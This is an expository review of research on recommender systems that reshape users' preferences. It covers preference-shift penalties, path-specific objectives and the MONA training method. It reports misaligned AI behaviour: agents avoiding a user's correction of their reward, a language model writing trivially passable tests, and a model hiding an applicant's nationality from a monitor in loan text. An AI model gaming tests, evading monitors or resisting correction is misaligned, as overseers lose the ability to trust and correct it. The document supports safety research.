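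Carroll and colleagues use both the initial-preference baseline and the natural baseline for $u^{\text{safe}}$. They call holding it at the initial preferences "very crude", since people change their minds for many reasons. The natural baseline would ideally be how preferences would develop in someone who could see and take in all existing content and had full control over her own development. Since no such person exists to collect data from, they settle for a user whose feed is random, reasoning that this at least removes the recommender's influence on what she sees.

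### The penalized objective

The training objective takes the engagement of the user as she is at each step and subtracts a multiple of each measure:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t^\pi)\right] - \nu_1 D(u^\pi, u_0) - \nu_2 D(u^\pi, u^{\text{rnd}})$$

where $u^{\text{rnd}}$ stands for preferences under the random feed. Because each $D$ is itself a difference between two engagement values, the terms can be collected. Write $E_{\text{now}}$, $E_{\text{initial}}$ and $E_{\text{natural}}$ for the expected total value of the items she picks, as rated by the user as she is at each step, as she was at the start and as she would be under the random feed. The objective is then

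$$(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,E_{\text{now}} + \nu_1 E_{\text{initial}} + \nu_2 E_{\text{natural}}$$

The penalty is therefore a weighted vote among three versions of the user: the current one, the initial one and the one with the random feed. In the experiments the votes were equal, which corresponds to setting both multipliers to one third. If Alice's next slate offers only the political video and the recipe, picking the political video scores higher on her present engagement, at 0.8 against 0.6. With three equal votes, the recipe wins by 2.4 to 1.4.

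Carroll and colleagues describe the mixture as hedging their bets about what a preference shift is worth, given that current systems implicitly price it at zero. One of the three voters is still the Alice whom the recommender can reshape, so the incentive to reshape her remains and the other two have to outvote it. (Other methods try to remove the incentive by changing the objective.)

### The experiment

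Nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth, so the researchers tested everything on simulated people whose preferences they knew. The learned network received only these people's slates and choices, as it would with real logs.

The researchers placed preferences and items on a circle, so that a user at 130° gets most from items at 130° and dislikes items at 310°. Users started out near 130°. The researchers set $\beta$ to 1 for users at 80° and 4 for users at 270°, so users at 270° choose much more consistently. When a slate contains all items in equal amounts, the logit formula gives an average of 0.45 points per step for a user at 80° and 0.86 for a user at 270°. A recommender can therefore gain by moving users towards 270°. It can do this because the simulated users expect future slates to look like the present one and drift towards preferences that such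 slates would satisfy. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences for convenience.

The logs consisted of 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, 7,500 for training the network and 2,500 for testing it. On the test trajectories, the network predicted preferences about as well as exact inference that used the true rule of preference change. It also reproduced the drift of 1,000 users under a random feed fairly closely.

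The researchers then trained four recommenders, one-step and long-horizon, with and without the penalty. The first results come from training and scoring them directly on the true simulated users, with no learned network in between:

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
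| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender shifted users' preferences away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. Users were highly engaged, but what they ended up consuming would have been neutral on average by their initial preferences and mildly unappealing by their undisturbed preferences. The one-step recommender had the same effect to a lesser degree. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender produced less engagement, but its recommendations matched users' initial and undisturbed preferences much better, and users' actual preferences stayed closer to both.

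A real developer would have to train on the learned network instead, because training an unfinished recommender on the public is expensive and possibly harmful. Carroll and colleagues also trained a long-horizon system in this simulation, and it got a sum of 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it when scored on the true users.

### How much the scores establish

The researchers trained the penalized systems to maximize exactly the equally weighted sum in the last column, so the penalized long-horizon system's score of 16.05, against 6.33 for the unpenalized one, mostly confirms that the training worked. The paper treats the sum as a better proxy for true value than any one of its parts, and on that basis reports that the unpenalized long-horizon system is 35% worse than the one-step system, which is 40% worse than the penalized long-horizon system. Those percentages won't persuade someone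 who doubts that the baselines track what is good for users. The plots of users' final preferences are somewhat better evidence, since the objective never directly rewarded a user's position on the circle, but they too look like an improvement only to someone who already accepts the baselines.

Engagement fell from 7.49 for the most engaging system to 5.28 with the penalty. This drop of about 30% is large, though the paper calls it slight. The 30% figure may overstate the loss, because part of the 7.49 came from making users easier to please, which the penalty is meant to discourage. The drop is only 8% against the one-step system without a penalty, and for the systems trained in simulation it was 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48. Adding the penalty even raised the one-step system's engagement, though the researchers regard its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary. A company deciding whether to adopt the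 penalty would probably still look at the 30%.

Under the penalized long-horizon system, users also consumed items that suited their initial preferences (a score of 6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). The formula therefore gives a "distance" from the initial baseline of −0.93, which the objective rewards. Some of this mismatch may be harmless in a ten-step session, but taken further it becomes lock-in.

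The learned network's errors are more worrying for anyone who would use the method as a safety check. It gave the unpenalized long-horizon system a sum of 8.91, when the true sum was 6.33. It underestimated engagement (5.58 instead of 7.49) and overestimated how the initial and natural selves would rate the outcome, which means it missed much of the shift. For the unpenalized system trained in simulation, the estimated score by natural preferences was +1.48 and the true one was −1.83, so a developer would have concluded that undisturbed users would be mildly pleased when they would have been displeased. The estimates for the penalized systems were much closer, at 14.87 against a true 16.05 and 15.15 against 15.52. A likely reason for the difference is that an aggressive recommender produces histories unlike any in the logs. If so, the forecasts will be least accurate for the systems that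 most need checking.

Carroll and colleagues reply that the network still ranked the penalized systems above the unpenalized ones. That is enough for a developer choosing between two candidates as different as these. It doesn't help much in deciding whether a single recommender is fit for release, where the level of the score matters.

The logs were also unusually helpful. In half of the trajectories, a recommender picked at random among slates that each concentrated on one type of content. In the other half, it showed an even mixture of content types 80% of the time and a random concentrated slate otherwise. The paper calls one half goal-directed, but neither rule, as described, responded to the user. The even mixture is also the feed that defines the natural baseline, so about 40% of the logged slates came from the condition the network later had to predict. The researchers chose this design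 to represent a platform that had previously run something similar to a random feed.

Most platforms' logs are not like this. As *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) explains, whether a recommender shows an item, where and to whom depends on its earlier estimate of the item's appeal, so click rates mix appeal with exposure. One of the datasets the paper uses, KuaiRand, contains videos that a platform inserted into feeds at random, but its viewing histories still come from the ordinary recommended feed. Platforms can create better data by running experiments. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each, in which the researchers replaced a random part of what people saw with titles from a chosen category. That experiment measured effects on choices, so finding out whether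 people's tastes had changed would require comparing the groups again after they had all returned to the same feed.

### Is a random feed like having no recommender?

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find the idea of penalizing the wrong kind of shift promising but write that "the execution is lacking", and they criticize the random feed in particular. A random feed has its own influence on users. Without a recommender, Alice would search for recipes, follow a few cooks, ask her friends or switch off her phone. A random feed would instead show her car repairs, election speeches and cartoons, most of which she would never have looked for. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where articles from the opposing side make people more partisan, a random feed would polarize everyone on the left and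 right.

The baseline also depends on what happens to be in the catalogue. If a platform doubles its stock of political videos, a random feed becomes more political, and so do Alice's "natural" preferences, although nothing about Alice has changed. In the experiment the catalogue was uniform and the simulated users had to pick something from every slate, so neither problem could arise. (The paper mentions that an extra option to pick nothing would fix the second of these.)

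Carroll and colleagues defend the random feed only as an approximation. They use it alongside the initial baseline because they trust neither fully, and they accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the penalty will sometimes count against a harmless system. These limits seem reasonable when the penalty serves as a warning that prompts someone to investigate. They are harder to accept in a training objective, because the recommender is then trained towards every error in the baseline.

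Ashton and Franklin doubt that a better stand-in would solve the problem, because some people welcome the changes a recommender causes. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't. If a cooking feed got him to like them, his tastes would differ from those he would have developed on his own, and he would be grateful for the change.

### When the choice model is wrong

Carroll and colleagues tested the effect of a mistaken choice model by giving the network wrong values of $\beta$. The network still predicted preferences fairly well, though larger errors in $\beta$ made its predictions worse. They also found that a wrong choice model predicts choices less accurately on new data, so a developer can notice the problem and improve the model. But they varied only $\beta$, which represents how consistently people choose. They still assumed that people choose from the slate by the value of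 each item, with no other purpose in mind.

More general results on such errors are mixed. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when a system infers a person's reward function from their actions, even an arbitrarily small error in its model of how people act can make the inferred preferences badly wrong. When actions are continuous, one can construct, for any assumed model and any dataset, a true pattern of behaviour that is arbitrarily close to the model but makes the squared error in the inferred parameters more than half its largest possible value. The construction is adversarial because it alters people's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

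Their more encouraging theorem adds a condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, it rules out cases in which making an option more rewarding first makes a person less likely to choose it and later more likely. Under this condition, with $\theta^*$ for the true preference parameters and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert_2^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

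where $D_{KL}$ measures how far the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$ departs from the true behaviour $\pi^*$, and $c$ is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to preferences. Halving the error in the choice model halves the bound on the error in the preferences. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated tasks and with data from people playing a simple landing game, though they also give an ordinary navigation problem that breaks the condition. All of this concerns preferences that stay fixed. A simulation of changing preferences feeds each estimate into the next, and the theorem doesn't cover errors that build up in this way.

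A system can misjudge a person's preferences if it is wrong about which options she could have chosen. If Alice buys expensive peanuts because she didn't notice the cheap ones, a system that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes paying more. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) says that in the most extreme case, the system mistakes a person's choice for the worst one available and infers the opposite of her actual preferences. Inferences from recommender logs are prone to this kind of error because people scroll past items without looking at them and can always close the app.

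People also choose content partly to influence what the recommender will show them next. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 participants listen to songs on a music player built for the study. The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and gave everyone one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned people's tastes. Participants told that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adjusted their behavior on real platforms to influence their recommendations. Some ignore content they like to avoid being shown too much of it.

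This matters more for estimating preference shifts than for ordinary recommendation. Suppose Alice skips a song she secretly enjoys because she knows the app will play her twenty more like it if she doesn't. The platform then introduces a recommender that ignores skips, and she starts listening to the song. Her tastes are the same, but a network trained with the logit model will estimate that the new recommender shifted them. The forecasting method depends on the choice rule staying the same when the policy changes, and Alice's choice rule changed with the recommender.

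One response is to assume less about how users choose. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) learns the choice rule from data and tests whether the preferences it infers for 25 items stay the same when users see those items 1.9 times as often. A learned rule is more flexible, but both the rule and the preferences then have to be inferred from the same choices.

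### What logged behaviour leaves open

A network can predict every choice perfectly and still have the preferences wrong. Someone who picks recipes over politics 73% of the time may value recipes one point more and choose rather erratically ($\beta = 1$), or value them a quarter of a point more and choose very consistently ($\beta = 4$). Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that several beliefs about preferences can fit the same choices, but report that this caused no trouble in their experiments. In those experiments, the choice rule was known, all preferences had the same strength and differed only in direction, and the network could only output beliefs of a suitably smooth shape. With real users, a developer has to assume such restrictions.

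Biechy, Li and colleagues prove a result of this kind in *From Observation to Intervention* (2026). In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that each turn out well with some fixed probability, and she learns from experience which are best. A biased user misperceives some outcomes. Suppose she recognizes 90% of good outcomes as good but mistakes 30% of bad ones for good. Two shows that are really good 90% and 50% of the time will then seem good to her 84% and 60% of the time. She therefore behaves exactly like an unbiased user in a world where those are the true figures, so an observer who sees only choices can't tell the two users apart, however long they watch.

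Biechy and colleagues also show that intervention can sometimes succeed where passive observation fails. Suppose the user has confirmation bias, meaning that she discounts bad outcomes more the surer she is that an option is good. The observer can then arrange a finite, computable number of failures, after which an unbiased user will give up on the option and a biased one will stick with it. This test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on what the user believes, and whether passive observation could ever detect confirmation bias remains an open problem. The theorem doesn't transfer directly to recommender logs, which also contain the slates, but it suggests that a better network won't solve this kind of problem. Intervention is an awkward solution here, because deliberately disappointing people to learn what they want is another way of influencing them.

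A preference can also appear to change in the logs when it hasn't. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people who have fixed tastes and discover them by trying things. When two goods always come together, people can't tell which one they enjoy, and their evaluations shift in ways that resemble changing preferences. If a feed shows Alice political cooking programmes, it could be months before she can tell, or the network can infer, whether she likes politics. Once she finds out, the logs will show a shift even though her tastes haven't changed.

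In other cases the recommender changes while the person's preferences stay the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies a field experiment on a video platform in which a temporary change to the feed had lasting effects, because the recommender kept learning from users' behavior during the change. Someone who looked only at what users watched afterwards might conclude that their tastes had changed. The study has no direct measure of how far the platform's estimate of each user's tastes was from their real tastes, so it uses the amount of celebrity content in each user's feed before the change as a rough proxy.

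A platform could also ask users what they prefer. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a user's single guess about how she would rate a particular film predicted her later rating better than all the machine's signals combined. Adding the guess to those signals cut the error by a quarter. Most users ignored the prompts to guess, however. What people say they prefer can also differ greatly from what they click on. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news categories that 698 users had said they preferred with the ones they clicked on. On average, only 23% of the categories a user had either named or clicked on were both named and clicked on, although 77% of users had named the category they clicked on most. Neither list is simply the true one, because clicks partly reflect what the recommender offered and answers partly reflect how people like to see themselves. But a platform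 that had asked Alice at the start would have a record of her initial preferences that didn't depend on a choice model.

### What has followed

Simulating users under an untested recommender, the first half of the proposal, has since become an active line of work, mostly aimed at increasing engagement. For *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), Li, Xu and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and ByteDance built a simulator from the logs of 2.5 million users of a short-video platform. It takes a user's history and predicts whether the user would like, share, dislike or comment on an item. During training, a recommender proposes several items for the same history, and the simulator's predicted response to each serves as the reward.

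In the experiments, that reward was the predicted rating, from one to five, with no term for how the user might change. The formula allows a weighted mixture of signals, so a developer could add such a term. Li and colleagues don't attempt it, but the simulator might even supply a rough initial baseline if the developer gave it only the first month of Alice's history and had it predict how she would rate today's items.

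Researchers have also started to test simulators against real behaviour, which the 2022 experiment did not do. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses 64,729 shopping sessions from a large Asian platform and the results of an A/B test in which the platform gave two recommenders to different groups of real customers. Of the simulators compared, the one trained with the paper's own method came closest to reproducing the real difference between the two recommenders. *AlignUSER* (2026) makes a similar comparison with 55 past A/B tests on a food platform, judged by how many pages people visited. These tests cover behaviour over one or several sessions, so a simulator could pass them all and still be wrong about what Alice will want next year, or what she would have wanted if the platform had not influenced her.

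No published study seems to have tested the penalty on real users. The most similar later work is *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), in which Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues look for recommenders that balance clicks against harm while users' interests respond to what they see. They tested their method on partly synthetic film data, and it requires someone to decide which content is harmful, which the baselines were meant to avoid.

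The closest live experiment predates the penalty. Facebook (2021) reported that limiting how much its recommender amplified certain preferences reduced people's exposure to problematic content and raised overall engagement by 2%. This is a hint that restraint need not reduce engagement by 30%, but the company was suppressing content it already considered bad, and it did not compare users' preferences with their earlier ones or with those they would have developed undisturbed. A live test of the natural baseline would have to keep some users on a random feed until their tastes developed under it, and many would presumably leave before then.

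## Can the incentive to change preferences be removed instead?

A penalty on measured shifts is meant to outweigh the incentive to change Alice's preferences, but it leaves that incentive in place. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing it. The method scores each action as if the person's preferences had followed a default course that the action couldn't affect, so a recommender trained this way gains nothing by changing what Alice wants.

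The strong left user in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation shows the difference. With the same numbers as before, in which one right-wing article raises his probability of clicking on left-wing ones from 0.4 to 0.44, the expected clicks over 30 recommendations are:

| Plan | Ordinary score | Score with preferences held at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 left-wing articles | 12 | 12 |
| One right-wing article, then 29 left-wing ones | 12.86 | 11.7 |

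An ordinary recommender scores higher by opening with the right-wing article. When recommendations are scored by the default preferences, opening with that article loses 0.3 clicks with no offsetting gain.

### Influence as a means to an end

The proposal relies on causal influence diagrams like Kasirzadeh and Evans's, in which arrows lead from the AI's decisions to its rewards, here called utilities. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. An AI has one over a variable $X$ if its score would change when it could choose its effect on $X$ separately from all its other effects. Formally, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some alternative decision $d$,

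$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the AI observes when it decides, and $\mathcal{U}$ is its total utility. $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility the AI would get if $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$, while everything else followed from the AI's actual decision.

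Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive can exist only if the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision through $X$ to a utility. Any such chain makes the incentive possible, but whether it is present depends on the numbers in the model.

In a recommender, content influences the user's opinions, which in turn influence clicks. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a predecessor of *Agent Incentives*, points out that the incentive to change opinions exists only if content influences opinions and the new opinions influence the objective. A developer can hardly stop content from influencing people, but can change what the objective depends on.

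An instrumental control incentive is narrower than the influence incentive that Carroll and colleagues (2024) define. An influence incentive requires only that every optimal policy changes the person, while an instrumental control incentive also requires the change to help the AI score higher. Everitt and colleagues say that their concept ignores side effects, so an AI may have no instrumental control incentive over Alice's opinions even if every optimal policy changes them.

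### Which parts of the world are delicate

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world into a delicate part and a robust part. Delicate state is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action can easily do harm. Alice's political beliefs are a good candidate for delicate state. The bandwidth her videos use is robust because the platform knows exactly what it costs.

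A state can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of political views, or nobody may trust the designers to write one down. A share price may be subtle because the law forbids traders to profit from deliberately moving it. In such cases, leaving the delicate state out of the reward function isn't enough. Even if the reward depends only on clicks, the system can still have an incentive to change a user's beliefs, because those beliefs affect what the user clicks.

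Removing the incentive makes an AI safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to make it worse. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to software that makes users type out a full command before it deletes their files, which prevents accidents but doesn't hinder an attacker. Their method suits states that are similarly hard to damage by accident and easy to damage on purpose.

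### Scoring an action against a default course

Let $a$ be the action the AI is considering, $\bar a$ a default action, $\pi$ the policy the AI expects to follow afterwards, and $\mathbf{Z}$ the delicate state over time. The path-specific objective is, up to a constant,

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the total utility that would result if the AI took action $a$ and then followed $\pi$, while the delicate state took the values it would have had after $\bar a$. The constant is the utility of the default action. It is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

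To apply this to Alice, a developer first estimates how her preferences would develop after the default action. The developer then simulates the candidate action, using those estimated preferences wherever the simulation depends on what Alice prefers, such as in predicting whether she clicks or closes the app.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) group the path-specific objective with objectives that rate outcomes by a person's undisturbed preferences, but their formula is slightly different. In their formula, the real Alice acts on her changed preferences, and her undisturbed preferences are used only to rate the outcome. Suppose undisturbed Alice likes a clean kitchen but hates cleaning. An assistant could then score well by making her love cleaning, because she would clean the kitchen, which her undisturbed self values. Under the path-specific objective, the simulated Alice still hates cleaning,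 so the kitchen stays dirty and the assistant gains nothing. The path-specific objective therefore removes the incentive more thoroughly, but it also gives the assistant no credit for a change that Alice might have welcomed.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default course:

| Default | How preferences develop in the scoring | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | They stay as they are | A record of them, and reason to expect little change |
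| State baseline | They follow an assumed rule | Knowledge of how they usually develop |
| Policy baseline | They develop as they would under a trusted default policy | A simulation of the person and the system together |

Suppose an election is coming. A fixed state holds Alice's interest in politics at today's level. A state baseline might add a little interest each week. A policy baseline would simulate her with a random feed, for example, and use whatever level of interest she developed. Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three and regard the other two as heuristics.

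All three remove the incentive even when they predict Alice badly, as long as the default course doesn't depend, even indirectly, on the action being scored. A bad default leads to poor recommendations, but it doesn't reward the system for changing her preferences. This is an advantage over the penalty, which works only as well as the developer can estimate the shift.

The paper's formulas restart these defaults from the person's current state at each decision, so the defaults include the effects of every earlier change, whoever caused it. Freezing preferences at their starting values instead would bring the method closer to the initial baseline.

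### Frozen models and counterfactual rewards

Several earlier proposals are special cases of the path-specific framework. Everitt and colleagues, for example, suggested a frozen preference model for recommenders. The developer trains a separate model of the user's preferences and rewards the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, not for real clicks. The recommender still gains by showing Alice things she likes, but it gains nothing by changing her preferences, because the model stays the same. In the path-specific framework, the frozen model is a fixed state.

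The frozen model has to predict what the original Alice would click on. If the developer trains it on ordinary logs, it may learn that people click on outrage after an hour of outrage, and the reward will then include the effect the developer wanted to exclude. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered that post alone.

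*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same idea to an AI that can alter its own reward function. In one example, an agent should gather diamonds, but a faulty reward function rewards it for rocks. The user corrects the fault if the agent passes by, and the agent can also reach tiles that change its rewards. An ordinary agent uses these tiles to get rewards for both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.

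An agent that judges the future by its current reward function has no reason to do that, but it may have a reason to avoid the user. If it considers that a correction would make it stop gathering rocks, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it plans as though it would keep its current reward function, it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

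Suppose an assistant scores the future by Alice's present preferences but predicts that it will serve her new ones if she changes. It then has an incentive to stop her from changing. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having an incentive to preserve someone's preferences from having no incentive to change them, and say that having no incentive is often better. The path-specific objective avoids both incentives because it scores outcomes by the default preferences, as if the AI's later actions responded to those preferences too.

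*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* also describes a counterfactual reward, which corresponds to a policy baseline. The AI optimizes the reward function that its users would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. It can therefore plan for changes of mind that would have happened anyway. The AI still has an incentive to find out what that reward function would have been, and the paper warns that it might forcefully interrogate the user to do so.

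These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the AI's actions. That is reasonable for a function stored in a computer, but not for Alice's preferences, which affect what she buys and how she votes. Farquhar and colleagues drop this assumption.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push this person into the river, which earns no points but clears the path. To check the results, the researchers also calculate a score that deducts 11 points for a push, but they never train the agents on it.

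| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Reward after deducting for pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, sometimes acting at random | Usually takes the long way | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The researchers treat the person's position as delicate and hold it fixed in the scoring, which assumes that the person stays on the path. Under that assumption, pushing the person doesn't clear the short way, so the long way is the best option. The researchers admit that the designers could simply have added the penalty for pushing in this example. The method is meant for cases in which nobody knows what the penalty should be.

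In the third row, the agent acts at random a tenth of the time, so it occasionally pushes the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short route, because the scoring starts from the present state, in which the person is already in the river. An agent that still assumed the person was on the path would take the long route unnecessarily.

Farquhar and colleagues say that this is often what we want. That seems right if the agent had nothing to do with the person falling in, but less so if the agent accidentally caused it. If a recommender accidentally gets Alice hooked on political videos, a fixed-state objective that starts from her present preferences will favour serving her more of them, just as it would if she had developed the interest on her own.

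### Testing it on a simulated news feed

The main experiment uses the simulated recommendation environment that Krueger and colleagues built. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type $x$ has a loyalty $g_x$, which determines how often such users turn up, and an interest $W_{x,y}$ in each article type $y$. When the recommender shows article type $\hat y$ to a user of type $x$, the simulation makes two updates:

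$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,\hat y} \qquad\qquad W_{x,\hat y} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat y} + 0.003$$

It then rescales that user type's interests so that their overall size stays the same. So users come back more often when they like what they see, and become more interested in whatever they see. The researchers based the second effect on evidence that people find a news story more believable if they have seen it before.

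Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with population-based training, which repeatedly copies the best recommenders. Across 20 trials, population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but users' interests drifted faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less drift below it. This suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before selection can exploit the incentive.

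One proposed remedy is context swapping, in which the developer trains many recommenders on separate copies of the user population and moves each one to a different copy at every step. If a recommender makes its users more predictable, the benefit then goes to the recommender that gets those users next. In a small test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Without context swapping, agents that should have looked only one step ahead learned to cooperate with their future selves in 10 of 30 runs. Context swapping eliminated this behaviour. It didn't work in the news feed, because the copies diverge as the users change, and the best recommendations for one copy may be wrong for the next.

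Farquhar and colleagues repeated the news-feed simulation with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate and used the path-specific score to choose which recommenders to copy. They tried three defaults, which froze interests at their starting values, assumed that each user's favourite topic gained slightly at every step, or simulated interests under random recommendations. All three slowed the drift by similar amounts, though the simulated random feed slowed it marginally more. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer.

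In this experiment, context swapping at first reduced the drift in users' interests, because it slowed the recommenders' learning and less accurate recommenders cause less drift. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests eventually drifted further.

The researchers treated loyalty as robust, reasoning that a recommender may legitimately win loyalty through good service. As they intended, none of the methods noticeably changed how fast loyalties shifted. The incentive to drive away unpredictable users remained, because the path-specific objective protects only what the designers label delicate.

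### Influence without an incentive

The path-specific recommenders still caused drift, and so did one that chose articles at random, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. Accurate recommenders cause more drift than random ones because they keep showing people the same topics. An accurate recommender can therefore narrow Alice's interests even if it gains nothing from doing so.

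*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal account of intention in which an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a causal chain runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. By this standard, removing the chain that runs through Alice's preferences guarantees that an AI doesn't change them intentionally, but they may still change a great deal.

Farquhar and colleagues worry that the content a user finds most interesting, given his present worldview, may also radicalize him. A path-specific recommender would choose it because his default self would click on it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* makes the general point that lacking an incentive to influence one variable matters in practice only if no other variable is a proxy for it. If the videos that calm people like best also make them angry, a recommender rewarded for pleasing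 calm people will behave much as if it were rewarded for making them angry.

Many ordinary recommenders are already designed as if preferences never change. They have no model of how people change, but people still respond to what they see. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) treats this influence as an unintended side effect.

A platform's intervention can also have the opposite of its intended effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a field experiment on a "sleep reminder" campaign meant to reduce late-night use of a short-video platform. Late-night engagement rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, which the paper attributes to the recommender learning how much demand there was for the content the campaign promoted. The experiment measured use rather than preferences, and it didn't test a system without an incentive, because the recommender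 was learning from engagement. It does show, however, that designers' good intentions are weak evidence of stability.

Whether the path-specific method is safe therefore depends on how people respond to unintended influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to persuade them in many directions. They also accept that nobody can fully prove stability. A single harmful case would disprove it, but harmless cases show only that those particular behaviours were harmless. Beliefs that hold up through an evening of videos might still change over years of daily conversation with the same assistant.

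A penalty on measured shifts would at least register this drift. A stricter approach would forbid an AI from altering the natural course of preferences at all. Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that in most of their examples, the only policy this rule allowed was to do nothing.

### Why a trial can't measure the score

A developer can estimate the path-specific score for effects within a single step by showing a video to one group of users and withholding it from another. Farquhar and colleagues explain that this method generally fails over longer periods, citing a theorem that Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005.

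Suppose a recommender shows Alice a cooking video and she buys a pan. The pan makes later recipes more useful to her, which the objective counts as an effect on the world. Owning it also makes her like cooking more, which the objective excludes as an effect on her preferences. To score the video, the developer has to know how many recipes Alice would click on if she owned the pan but her tastes had developed as if she had never bought it.

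A trial can compare people who saw the video with people who didn't, but no participant can have the pan for its effect on usefulness while lacking it for its effect on taste. Recruiting more people therefore doesn't help. This problem arises whenever a variable lies on both a causal chain that the objective counts and one that it cuts.

In a simulation, the developer can set the pan and the tastes separately. With real people, the developer has to make assumptions about how the actual and hypothetical cases relate, which it can't fully check with a trial. The developer also has to draw the causal diagram, observe at least part of the person's mental state and decide where preferences end and the rest of the world begins. For example, a habit of opening the app at breakfast could count as part of either.

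### A later version for language models

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies a related idea to language models. Training rewards each step for its immediate result and for how much an overseer expects it to help later. The overseer judges this without seeing what the step led to. The AI can therefore learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

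The paper proves that an AI trained this way has instrumental control incentives over the current step's state and rewards but none over later ones. It describes the frozen preference model as a special case. Because *MONA* removes the incentive to control anything at later steps, a designer doesn't have to decide which parts of the world are delicate.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. The model trained with *MONA* earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on thorough tests it had not seen. In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to approve it. Ordinary training taught it to hide the applicant's nationality in the text where a monitor would miss it, and *MONA* prevented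 this.

Neither experiment involved changing anyone's preferences, but the programming one is a fair analogy because the model could alter the standard used to judge its later work.

The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. In the loan experiment, the hidden messages could return when approval depended on outcomes. An overseer who judges in January whether some advice will be good for Alice gives the assistant no reason to change her by March. Rewarding the January advice according to what Alice says in March would give the assistant that reason.

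The method's drawback is that the AI can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize. In early 2025, the researchers thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, but they recommended studying it with much more capable systems in mind.

*MONA* also does nothing about influence that earns reward within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) say that it can't solve sycophancy and that an AI still has an incentive to mislead the overseer whose approval it needs. It doesn't guarantee that a model won't manipulate people over many steps either, because the model may have picked up that tendency elsewhere in its training. *MONA* only ensures that this stage of reinforcement learning doesn't reward it.

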